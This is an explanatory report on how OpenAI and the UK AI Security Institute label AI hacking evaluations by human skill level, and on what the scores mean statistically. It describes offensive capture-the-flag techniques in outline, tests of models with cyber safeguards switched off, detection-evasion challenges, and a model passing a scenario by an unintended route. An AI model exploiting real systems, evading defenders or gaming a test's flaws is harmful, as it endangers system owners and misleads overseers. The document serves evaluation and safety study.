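# Skill-level labels for AI hacking ability: how developers and government testers assign them and what they show

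## What a skill-level label on a hacking test refers to

Skill-level labels are words for human experience, such as "high-school", "apprentice" or "expert-level". AI developers and government testers attach them to hacking tests, to the scores that AI models get on those tests, and to the people who might misuse a model. The words come from careers or student contests, and they give readers outside computer security a rough idea of how far a model could help someone break into computer systems. In April 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, succeeds on "expert-level" tasks 73% of the time.

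The 73% figure means little unless the reader knows what the tasks were, why UK AISI called them expert-level, how many attempts the model had at each, and how much computing it could use per attempt. "Expert" describes the tasks. The 73% alone is not enough to conclude that the model or the person using it is an expert, though readers can easily make that mistake.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

Most of the evidence behind these labels comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. Each task is a program, website or file with a deliberate weakness and a short hidden text string, the flag, that only someone who exploits the weakness should be able to read. Submitting the flag shows that the attack worked. The format comes from hacking contests, many of them "jeopardy-style", in which teams pick from a board of separate challenges and earn points for each flag. In its competition rules, CSAW (2025),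 a contest organised by New York University students, announced about 20 challenges per round, each worth 1 to 500 points.

CSAW uses the usual task categories. In web tasks, the solver gets a site with a flaw, such as a login form that passes a visitor's text straight to the database. In cryptography tasks, the solver gets a message encrypted with a weak or misused cipher. In reverse engineering, the solver must work out what a program does without its source code. Binary exploitation starts from a similar program, but the solver sends it input that corrupts its memory and makes it run commands the solver chooses. In forensics tasks, the solver looks for traces in, say, a disk image or a recording of network traffic. A miscellaneous category covers the rest.

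*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* describes a cryptography task from picoCTF, a contest for school pupils and students. A server encrypts text by combining it with a secret string of bits, the keystream, using an operation called XOR. Applying XOR again with the same keystream restores the text. The server's mistake is to use the same keystream twice. The solver sends a text of their own, gets the encrypted version back and XORs the two, which gives the keystream. XORing the keystream with the encrypted flag then gives the flag. The solution takes few steps, and the difficulty lies in noticing the mistake.

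### How an AI agent attempts a task

A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it instructions and tools and runs its commands. The testers start an isolated environment that holds the task. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model uses the output to write its next command. This repeats until the model finds the flag or reaches a limit. A program compares the submitted flag with the stored one and marks the attempt as a success or a failure.

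The quality of the scaffold changes the score. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes how two weeks of work on one model's instructions, command-line tool and agent design raised its success rate on AISI's development tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. Anthropic saw something similar when it entered Claude models in picoCTF 2025. Progress was slowest when a researcher pasted the challenges into a chat window by hand, and much faster once Claude could work directly in Kali Linux, an operating system with ready-made hacking tools.

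Testers also decide when to stop an attempt. In the experiment with the picoCTF tasks, a model could make up to 15 tool calls. More often the limit is a token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one). In its April 2026 evaluation, UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its two lower difficulty levels and 50 million on the two upper ones, so scores from the lower and upper levels are not directly comparable.

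Budgets of that size are recent. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that for about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after testers raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An attempt with the 50-million-token budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

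A small token budget lowers scores most on the hardest tasks. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time the task would take a skilled human, so a tight limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are likely to have the highest labels. UK AISI also estimated that one recent model succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take an expert about 40 minutes when it has 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take about 4 hours when it has 50 million. A low score on hard tasks may therefore reflect the budget, and if scores are still rising when testers stop increasing it, the published score is a lower bound.

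### Labels on tasks, on results and on attackers

A skill-level label on a test task is a *task tier*. For example, UK AISI labels tasks "expert-level" if they typically require a human to have more than ten years of experience.

A *result tier* is a skill word applied to a model's score, as in the claim that a model "performs at apprentice level". Assigning one requires a rule for turning success rates into a word, and the choice of rule can change the label. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in 2025 completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, and in the same year UK AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task. If solving one task in a tier earns its label, a 2025 model reached expert level, but if the bar is half the tasks, the best models that year only just reached apprentice level.

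An *actor tier* describes a person who might misuse a model. For example, a user with limited coding skills whom Anthropic banned for developing malware with Claude is near the bottom of the scale. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists uplift studies separately from CTF exercises because uplift studies measure how much better people perform a task with AI help. It also distinguishes capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. An expert might gain mainly speed from a model. A model could also score well on expert-level tasks but give a beginner little help, if the beginner does not know what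 to ask for or how to use a working exploit.

The CTF format limits how much solving a task shows about a model's ability to match a human attacker. UK AISI notes that even its expert-level CTFs test specific skills in isolation, whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across several machines. To test such chains, it uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out an attack from step to step. Models have improved quickly on these too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved its hardest range in every completed run. That is much stronger evidence about attacks than results on separate puzzles, but it covers only what the models do alone and doesn't show how much a given person would gain from using them.

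### Where a task's label comes from

The easiest way to label a task is by the contest it was written for. Tasks from school contests are labelled "high-school" and tasks from university contests are labelled "collegiate". Anyone can check such a label, but it shows the organisers' intended audience, and a single contest can include both easy and very hard challenges. Anthropic, for example, describes picoCTF as a contest for high-school pupils, with challenges from beginner to expert level.

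An expert's judgement is more specific to the task, since the expert can examine its steps and place it on a scale. The scale doesn't have to use career terms. For example, the 50 challenges in Rodriguez and colleagues are graded strawman, easy, medium or hard.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* expresses skill levels in years of experience, with apprentice-level tasks corresponding to less than one year and expert-level tasks to ten or more. These figures are estimates about a typical person, not measurements. Ten years spent defending company networks may teach someone very little about breaking ciphers, so the same task could be expert-level for one professional and routine for another with half the experience.

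Human solve time is the closest these labels come to resting on a measurement. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that UK AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its suite of self-contained exercises and used expert estimates for the rest. Data are scarcest for the long tasks, where the top labels would need them most. Only six tasks take eight hours or longer, and few people have been timed on those. UK AISI accepts that other experts might be faster or slower, but still considers timing more objective than the alternatives. Hacking contests provide another measure, the first solve time, which is how long the first team took to solve a task during the competition. Because it records only the fastest team, it will usually be shorter than an ordinary expert's time.

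Even accurate human completion times rank tasks only by how hard they are for people. UK AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, while it easily completes others that people find hard.

### The contests behind the words

The contest labels suggest a ladder from school to university to working life. The entry rules are looser than that.

Carnegie Mellon University runs picoCTF. The 2026 competition, held in March, was open to anyone aged 13 or over, alone or in a team of up to five. It has separate scoreboards for school pupils in the United States, for pupils and students in Japan and Africa, and for "All Other Players", where a working professional could enter for fun. Entrants' skill also varies widely. By Anthropic's count, only 6,533 of the 10,460 teams that took part in 2025 solved at least one challenge.

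CSAW calls itself a "beginner-level university CTF". Its 48-hour qualifying round in September 2025 was open to everyone, including high-school pupils, with no limit on team size. The 36-hour final in November admitted only enrolled undergraduates and graduate students from certain regions, in teams of at most four. The intended players listed in CSAW's *Capture the Flag '25* also include industry professionals who want to practise. A "collegiate" task from the qualifier and one from the final were therefore set for quite different groups of competitors, although the organisers and the style are the same. Other contests separate the levels more strictly. The ACTION AI Institute, which sponsors the iCTF, describes separate competitions for high-school teams and undergraduates in March 2026.

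"Professional", as a contest label, usually refers to the difficulty of the challenges and the strength of the strongest teams, and is a poor guide to who was allowed to play. Contests at the upper end include PlaidCTF and the qualifier for DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference. Professionals compete in them because the challenges are hard, but entry does not depend on occupation. Anthropic reports that about 70% of the teams that entered PlaidCTF in April 2025 solved nothing. Some other contests do select by occupation. The President's Cup, run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is open only to federal employees, military personnel and service academy cadets, and excludes contractors. Airbnb's contest in June 2025 was for invited teams from technology companies.

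Contest tasks have two further problems as tests of AI. First, solutions are often public, so a model's training data may include them. CSAW, for example, encourages players to post write-ups once a 24-hour embargo ends. Rodriguez and colleagues used unpublished challenges for this reason, and Anthropic lists the novelty of the challenges as one advantage of live contests. Second, solve counts and first solve times from recent open contests may partly measure the teams' AI agents rather than human skill. UMassCTF created an "Old Fashioned" division in 2026 because autonomous agents were clearing the easy and medium challenges, and LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans language models altogether.

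### One attempt or many

Testers repeat each task because an AI agent may solve it on one attempt and fail it on the next. They can report the results as pass@k, the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in k attempts, or as pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) shows that pass@1 equals the mean score over separate runs of the whole test.

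For one task the arithmetic is short. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails one attempt with probability 1 − p and fails all k with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it solves the task within 10 attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10) and within 12 attempts about 72% of the time. A reader who sees only "72%" could mistake an occasional success for a dependable skill.

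*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the formula works for a single task but not for the average of a whole test. A model with a pass@1 of 10% on a ten-task test has a pass@10 of about 65% if it solves each task one time in ten, but only 10% if it always solves one task and never solves the other nine. UK AISI's 73% is an average over five attempts per task, so it is consistent with either a model that reliably solves about three quarters of the expert-level tasks and never solves the rest, or one that solves each expert-level task about three times in four.

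Testers have to estimate p from the attempts they ran. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses a correction from earlier work on code generation. With c successes in n attempts, it estimates pass@k as one minus the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. For 2 successes in 20 attempts and k = 10, this gives 76%, against 65% from the simple formula. The gap is that wide mostly because two successes are too few for a reliable estimate.

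The appropriate number of attempts, k, depends on the consequences of failure. Someone attacking a copy of a program on their own computer can try as often as they can afford, and at $10 an attempt, a task with a 10% success rate costs about $100 per success on average. On a monitored network, the first failed attempt may raise an alarm, so pass@1 is more relevant. UK AISI's April 2026 ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have triggered security alerts.

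## OpenAI: high-school, collegiate and professional competition tasks

OpenAI took its labels from hacking contests. Since 2024 its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, have sorted CTF tasks into high-school, collegiate and professional tiers and reported a model's score on each as pass@k. In early 2026 the cards reported only the professional tier, and by July OpenAI had replaced the tasks in that tier because they had become too easy.

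### The first scores, in 2024

In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI tested GPT-4o on 172 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks from four categories: web application exploitation, reverse engineering, remote exploitation and cryptography. The model worked in Kali Linux, could use its tools for up to 30 rounds per attempt, and had 10 attempts at each task. It solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the collegiate tasks and 1% of the professional ones.

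OpenAI also described how GPT-4o failed. The model often started with a reasonable plan and corrected mistakes in its code, but it tended to stick with a plan that was not working or miss the one insight the task depended on. Sometimes it printed a large file that filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once.

Scores rose quickly. Later in 2024, OpenAI reported that o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 50% on high-school, 25% on collegiate and 16% on professional tasks.

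### Who sorts the tasks

The GPT-4o card defines the tiers as levels of contest. The later *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download and run, describes a different rule. OpenAI's "in-house cybersecurity expert" judged by hand what knowledge and skills each challenge required, so a hard task from a university contest could count as professional. OpenAI also required every collegiate and professional task, and most high-school tasks, to involve at least two linked exploitation steps and to be unsolvable by pasting in a textbook example.

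OpenAI kept this wording for collegiate and professional tasks in its cards until April 2026. The wording suggests that a single employee assigned the labels. OpenAI does not report whether a second expert checked them, which contests the tasks came from, or how many tasks each tier contains. It also does not report human solve times or scores for the CTF tasks.

OpenAI documents human performance better for its biology tests. *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, reports that 19 scientists with PhDs answered one set of questions about laboratory protocols and 12 answered another. For the second set, OpenAI uses the score of the 80th-percentile expert, 36.4%, as a threshold for the model. Readers can therefore compare the model with people who took the same test, which they cannot do for "professional-level" CTF tasks because that label is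 based on an expert's opinion of the tasks.

OpenAI selected its CTF tasks from publicly available challenges, so some of a model's success could come from memory. This would affect old and famous tasks most, whatever their tier. OpenAI points out that one of its biology datasets has never been published, so models cannot have learned the answers in training, but it offers no such assurance for the CTF tasks.

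### When the professional score is higher than the collegiate one

GPT-4o solved 1% of the professional tasks but none of the collegiate ones. If the tiers formed a scale of difficulty for models, its scores should have fallen from one tier to the next.

If OpenAI simply counted solved tasks, the inversion comes from just one professional task that GPT-4o solved, or at most two. A single success rounds to 1% only if there were at least 67 tasks, because one in 66 would round to 2%. Two successes would require at least 134 tasks, and three would require more than the 172 in the whole test. The professional tier therefore had at least 67 tasks, though OpenAI did not disclose its size.

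GPT-4o's one success on a professional task is weak evidence that those tasks were easier than the collegiate ones. If the collegiate tier had 50 tasks and GPT-4o had a 1% chance of solving each within its 10 attempts, it would still have had about a 60% chance of solving none. It is safer to conclude that the test could not distinguish the two upper tiers for a model this weak. A reader who treated the labels as successive skill levels would have concluded that GPT-4o had skipped the collegiate level.

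Some tasks with a higher skill label are also probably actually easier than some with a lower one, because a single contest can mix easy and very hard tasks. Sorting tasks by required skill should reduce this problem, but the expert is still judging what a person would need to know. An expert may label a task professional because it requires obscure knowledge, yet a model that has read the relevant documentation may find it easy. A model may also fail a task that looks collegiate if it requires patient trial and error and the model has only 30 rounds of tool use.

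### What counts as a solved task

By 2025 OpenAI had changed its scoring. The model now made 16 attempts at each task, and OpenAI reported pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt). OpenAI does not explain what "best set" means, and the score depends on it. If it means the 12 most successful of the 16 attempts, a task the model solved once counts as fully solved. If OpenAI instead averages over all possible groups of 12 attempts, as in the correction described in the previous section, one success in 16 counts as 75% of a solved task and two count as 95%.

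On either reading, a model gets nearly full credit for tasks it usually fails. For example, a model with a pass@12 of 76% could have an average success rate per attempt anywhere from 11% to 76%, depending on how evenly its successes are spread over the tasks.

The GPT-4o figures used 10 attempts, so they are slightly lower than pass@12 scores would have been. The tool limits probably matter more. OpenAI's later descriptions mention a Linux machine with common hacking tools and a harness (scaffold) through which the model runs commands, but they give neither a 30-round limit nor a token budget. The cards therefore don't show how much more work a 2025 model could do on each attempt than GPT-4o could.

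### From three tiers to one

OpenAI dropped the high-school tier first. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) explains that these tasks had become too easy to provide useful information about cybersecurity risk. Among the models compared in the card, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did best on collegiate tasks, followed by gpt-oss-120b.

A tier can also stop working as a test if a model has trained on its tasks. In the same card, OpenAI describes a version of the model, called cybermax, that it trained on CTF tasks to see how far someone could push its hacking ability. Because the training data included the collegiate tasks, OpenAI left cybermax out of the collegiate results.

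By December 2025 OpenAI had dropped the collegiate tier too. It wrote in the GPT-5.2-Codex card that it would focus on professional tasks because capabilities had risen and it was investing in more rigorous tests. One table in that card still describes the "Professional" test as covering high-school, collegiate and professional challenges, apparently a leftover from older versions. OpenAI had corrected the description by February 2026.

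The cards now report only the professional tier, so readers can no longer compare a model's results across levels, and "professional" is only the name of the test. In the 2024 cards, readers could see that o1-preview did three times as well on high-school tasks as on professional ones.

### The rise from 27% to 76%

OpenAI reported that scores on its CTF challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The increase could reflect a better model, different tasks or different test conditions.

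The CTF tasks seem to have stayed the same since July 2025. The GPT-5.2-Codex card lists the changes OpenAI made to its cybersecurity tests that year. In July, before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI added more recent challenges to the CTF set, balanced the types of challenge across difficulty levels and removed trivial tasks. The changes listed for August and November concern only its cyber range. Scores from before the July changes, including those of GPT-4o and o1-preview, come from a different set and do not belong on the same curve as later scores.

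The mix of tiers is harder to check because OpenAI has not published the number of tasks in each. A change in the mix could have affected the two percentages if they combine tiers, but not if both refer to the professional tier alone. OpenAI's list mentions no such change.

One important change in the conditions was compaction, which lets a model continue a task after its context window fills. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.2-Codex's result to it and writes that without it, a model's progress collapses when the window fills, which is close to one of the failures it had described for GPT-4o. GPT-5.2-Codex scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but much higher than earlier models, so the large jump probably came with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and was partly due to compaction.

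Whether that counts as a gain in hacking skill depends partly on how skill is defined. An attacker using the model would also benefit from compaction, so a realistic test should include it. But the gain comes from longer attempts, and GPT-5 might have scored higher in August if it had been able to work for longer. UK AISI's experiments with token budgets, described in the previous section, also suggest that models score higher when they can work for longer.

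### Differences that come from the testing method

OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that its scores are a lower bound, because other prompts, further training, longer attempts or a different scaffold could bring out abilities that its tests missed. Elicitation is the testers' term for drawing out a model's abilities, and uneven elicitation can create or hide gaps between models.

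Results from Irregular, an AI security company that tests models for OpenAI, show how much the scaffold may affect scores. In December 2025, OpenAI reported Irregular's average success rates for GPT-5.2-Codex as 79% on simulated network attacks and 80% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gave 68% and 75% for the same model, after Irregular ran it again with its own scaffold. OpenAI does not state whether both runs used the same challenges, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference.

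GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86% on the network attacks, below the 100% of GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older general-purpose model. Irregular ran the two models in different scaffolds. It also found that GPT-5.3-Codex often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to. Irregular restarted the model when this happened, and the score would have been lower without the restarts.

### The professional tier fills up

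OpenAI reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the professional tasks, and concluded that peak CTF performance had not materially changed. Even so, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a level in its safety framework that requires stronger safeguards. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its main cybersecurity tests. The professional CTF set was one of them, and the model's improvement on the other two led to the "High" classification.

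In March 2026, OpenAI used the same tasks and scoring for GPT-5.4 Thinking and published the CTF result only as a chart, without comment. In April, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 had saturated the test, meaning it scored too high for the test to measure further improvement. OpenAI therefore did not run it on GPT-5.5 Pro.

OpenAI changed the tasks for GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. In its July 2026 card, OpenAI describes most of its original CTF set, selected years earlier, as "fully saturated". The new set contains 63 challenges on which GPT-5.3-Codex had a low success rate even with a lot of computing power. Sol saturated this set too, scoring 96.7%.

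The new set separated some models that the old one could not. Terra scored above GPT-5.5 but below Sol, and Luna scored above GPT-5.4 but below GPT-5.5. OpenAI no longer describes how it sorts tasks by skill or how many attempts the models had. It still says the test measures whether models can solve "professional level" challenges, but it chose the new tasks by how often an earlier model failed them.

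Choosing tasks this way helps keep the test useful, but it makes the human label harder to interpret. Some of the 63 tasks may be routine for a professional and difficult only for GPT-5.3-Codex. The method also guarantees that GPT-5.3-Codex scores poorly, so the gap between its score and Sol's overstates how much models improved on professional contest tasks in general.

### The tests that took over

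Like UK AISI, OpenAI notes that CTF tasks test skills in isolation. It also says that the attack paths are fixed in advance and that the tasks do not show whether a model can plan a campaign, deceive people, hide its activity or adapt to a defender. In its cards from December 2025 to March 2026, OpenAI used the CTF set with two other tests and treated excellent results on all three as necessary but not sufficient for the "High" level.

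CVE-Bench is a public benchmark of 40 real vulnerabilities in web applications, of which OpenAI runs 34. The model receives a general description of its goal, but not the source code or a description of the flaw. OpenAI's own experts consider these vulnerabilities relatively straightforward, and the purpose is to measure consistency, so OpenAI reports pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, measured over three attempts. OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

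In the other test, its cyber range, OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials, which is even more lenient than pass@12. The company also adds scenarios over time, which changes the percentages of older models. The table shows the share of scenarios each model passed in the 11-scenario set OpenAI used in December 2025 and in the 15-scenario set it used from February to April 2026.

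| Model | 11 scenarios | 15 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 81.8% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 63.6% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 72.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | – | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 93.3% |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine scenarios in both columns, but its score dropped by more than 20 points because it failed all four new ones. OpenAI had not run GPT-5.2 Thinking on the new scenarios, and that model's 47% corresponds to seven passes out of 15. Comparing the 81.8% published in December with GPT-5.3-Codex's 80% in February would hide a clear improvement.

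One pass in the table also came from a flaw in the test. GPT-5.2-Codex solved a scenario called Leaked Token by a route that OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI fixed the flaw, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed the repaired scenario, but the table still shows GPT-5.2-Codex as passing.

With GPT-5.5, OpenAI added VulnLMP, a test in which the model searches widely used software for unknown vulnerabilities, sometimes for days. The test has no flag to capture and no percentage score. GPT-5.5 found credible memory errors but did not turn any into a complete working attack, and OpenAI took this as evidence that the model was below "Critical", the highest level in its framework. OpenAI reached the same conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol got further with one flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to crash the program.

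Recent cards include more results from outside testers. Irregular ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 197 challenges from FrontierCyber, a test that asks for new vulnerabilities in current software and devices. Sol solved 19. Its success rate was 11% on "easy" challenges, 12% on "medium", 5% on "hard" and zero on "elite". This is another case of a slightly higher score on a harder tier, but the easy and medium figures rest on 5 of 44 and 10 of 77 challenges, so the difference could easily be chance. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and UK AISI also tested GPT-5.5 before its release. UK AISI reported results on "expert-level" tasks, so OpenAI's cards still include a human skill label even where OpenAI's own tests no longer provide one.

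OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, released in September 2026, has reached the "Critical" level. OpenAI explains this rating without a skill label, saying that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The GPT-5.6 card had already reported results on ExploitBench, a test that also doesn't use skill labels. It uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and awards credit for each of 16 steps towards control of the program, so readers can see how far an attack got without knowing what level of contest the task resembles.

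Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, which supports the view that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. It also saw almost no progress in avoiding detection, with Astra succeeding on 52% of the evasion challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on 51%. In July, OpenAI had reported 56% for Sol on Irregular's evasion challenges.

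## The UK institute's scale of 2024, from non-expert to nation state

UK AISI also began with contest labels. In May 2024, it reported in its first published test results that several language models could solve simple hacking tasks aimed at high-school students but struggled with tasks aimed at university students. By November it had replaced these labels with its own scale, which runs from no skill to the skills of a well-resourced nation state. The words "apprentice", "practitioner" and "expert" in its later reports come from this scale.

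### School and university tasks in May 2024

According to UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, the high-school tasks were 83 public challenges from picoCTF and the university tasks were 12 from CSAW. The institute added 10 private tasks written by experts, which no model could have seen in training. It ran the tests in April 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), on five models that were already public. It identified the models only by colours, so readers cannot tell which companies made them.

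Each model had three attempts at each task, and one success counted as solving it. The most capable models solved more than half of the picoCTF tasks. They sometimes solved the CSAW reverse-engineering tasks but made no progress in any other CSAW category. They did about as well on the private tasks as on the public ones, so UK AISI thought it unlikely that leaked solutions explained the results.

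UK AISI warned that the contest challenges were educational and might not cover the skills that matter most in an attack.

In its other tests that spring, the institute sorted software tasks by how long it estimated an expert engineer would need, with short tasks taking under an hour and long ones more than four. For chemistry and biology, people with PhDs or relevant work experience answered the same kinds of question as the models, with web search and up to an hour for each. UK AISI based its claim that models had "expert-level knowledge" of these sciences on this comparison, but it had no such comparison group for hacking.

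### Seven levels

In November 2024, UK AISI published results on its new scale for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that October. It evaluated the model jointly with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), the forerunner of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes ran separate tests and described both in one technical report. In the UK half, the institutes define the levels as follows.

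| Level | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No skill | No cybersecurity skills in the area tested |
| 1 | Technical non-expert | Little or no knowledge of cybersecurity, but some technical expertise, as a software engineer might have |
| 2 | Cybersecurity apprentice | 1–3 years of professional cybersecurity experience |
| 3 | Cybersecurity practitioner | 3–10 years of professional cybersecurity experience |
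| 4 | Cybersecurity expert | A veteran with deep knowledge of different areas |
| 5 | Moderately resourced nation state | No further definition |
| 6 | Well-resourced nation state | No further definition |

Reviewers gave each task a level according to how capable they expected an attacker would need to be to solve it. The label is therefore a task tier based on an imagined attacker.

Levels 5 and 6 describe organisations, while levels 1 to 4 describe individuals. Years of experience do not capture a state's ability to put a large team on one target for months and pay for equipment. UK AISI had no tasks at levels 5 and 6. In their report on OpenAI's o1 a month later, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain that automated tests at these levels are inherently hard to prepare because such attackers are so sophisticated and well resourced. The suite had only two tasks at level 4 and few at level 3,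 so in practice the seven-level scale mostly separated non-expert tasks from apprentice tasks.

UK AISI has kept names from this scale but changed their definitions. An "apprentice" in the 2024 report has at least a year's experience, but AISI later used the word for people with less than a year. In July 2026, it still called its lowest tier "technical non-expert", but gave a data analyst as the example instead of a software engineer.

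### How UK AISI rates a task

The person who created a task, or who adapted it from a public contest, proposes its difficulty rating. A cybersecurity researcher at UK AISI then adjusts the ratings to make them consistent across the suite.

Each task can have up to nine ratings, one for each area of skill:

- finding vulnerabilities
- exploiting vulnerabilities
- social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access
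- writing and using malicious code
- network operations
- operating systems
- knowledge of critical national infrastructure
- planning an attack
- carrying out a long attack

For each area, the reviewers either choose a level or decide that the task does not test that skill. No task tests all nine.

DNS Cache Poisoning, one of the private tasks, is an example. When someone types a website's name, their computer asks a DNS server for the site's numeric address, and the server keeps recent answers in a cache. An attacker who plants a false answer there can send visitors to a machine of the attacker's choice. The reviewers rated the task level 1 for exploiting vulnerabilities and for malicious code, and level 2 for network operations. They judged that a software engineer new to security could handle the exploit and the code, but that the networking needed someone with at least a year in the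 profession.

"Apprentice-level task" is shorthand, because each task is rated separately in three areas. DNS Cache Poisoning, for example, is apprentice-level in network operations and non-expert in the other two. US AISI and UK AISI say that a task they call practitioner-level in one area may be rated higher in others.

UK AISI does not say how it assigns an overall tier to tasks with several ratings, but it appears to use the highest rating. The upgraded Sonnet failed only 3 of the 29 tasks in the overall non-expert tier, but 9 of the 25 tasks rated non-expert in operating systems (a 64% success rate). At least six of those nine must therefore be in a higher tier overall, presumably because they were harder in another area.

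Ratings by area also make failures hard to interpret. In the Chroot Jail task, the model has to break out of a restricted part of a computer's file system. The reviewers rated it level 2 for exploitation and operating systems but level 1 for network operations. A model with good networking skills could fail because it cannot write the exploit, and the failure would count against its networking. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledge this bias but think it is reduced because some tasks test only one area, the suite covers a wide range of skills, and a model's skills in different areas usually rise together.

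### What the contest data could add

The suite had 47 tasks. Experts inside and outside UK AISI wrote 32 of them privately, and the other 15 came from CSAW, the contest that had also supplied the "university" tasks in May. The suite no longer included picoCTF tasks. Reviewers now rated the CSAW tasks on the new scale and could give them any level. They rated one, Cookie Injection, which involves gaining administrator access to a website, as apprentice-level.

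For the CSAW tasks, the reviewers also had data on how contestants had performed. This was the only human performance data used for the ratings, and it covers less than a third of the suite. The reviewers estimated the difficulty of the private tasks without such data.

Even for the CSAW tasks, the models did not face quite the same problem as the contestants. UK AISI normally tells the model very little, often just where the flag is and that it should find it, and it cut down any more detailed instructions a contest may have given its players. A contest task could therefore be harder in the suite than it was for the students, in which case their results would make it look too easy.

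### The Claude 3.5 Sonnet results

UK AISI gave each model ten attempts at each task and reported pass@10, the share of tasks solved at least once in those attempts. The models worked in Kali Linux with a command line, a Python tool, file tools and Ghidra, a program for analysing software without its source code. The table compares the upgraded Sonnet with its previous version and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

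| Tier | Tasks | Upgraded Sonnet | Previous Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 29 | 90% | 82% | 52% |
| Apprentice | 14 | 36% | 29% | 0% |
| Practitioner or above | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These tiers add up to 46 tasks, but the full suite has 47. US AISI and UK AISI write that there were three tasks at practitioner level or above "that all models tested failed", so the missing task could be a fourth at that level that some model solved.

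At apprentice level, the upgraded Sonnet solved five of 14 tasks (36%) and the earlier Sonnet solved four (29%). The extra task is probably SQL Injection 3, an attack on a website's database that requires apprentice-level skill in finding vulnerabilities. Neither reference model solved it. The upgraded Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o is much larger, but part of it may come from the scaffold, because the two institutes had tuned their agents mainly for the two Sonnet models. They warn that this can create arbitrary differences.

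Results varied more by area than the overall tiers suggest. At the non-expert level, the upgraded Sonnet solved 72% of the 18 network tasks and 82% of the 17 exploitation tasks, up from its predecessor's 59% on exploitation. Above that level, it solved half of the four operating-system tasks but none of the four network tasks. It also failed all eight tasks that needed apprentice-level skill or more in planning or carrying out an attack. Treating its score of 36% at apprentice level as a measure of general ability would overestimate its networking skill, although four tasks are too few to tell by how much.

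US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* is a much shorter public summary released with the technical report. The only result it gives from the UK hacking tests is that the model solved 36% of the "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks, compared with 29% for the best reference model. It does not define "apprentice" or mention that the tier had 14 tasks and the model had ten attempts at each. The institutes did warn that small differences might fall within the margin of error and that the findings were preliminary.

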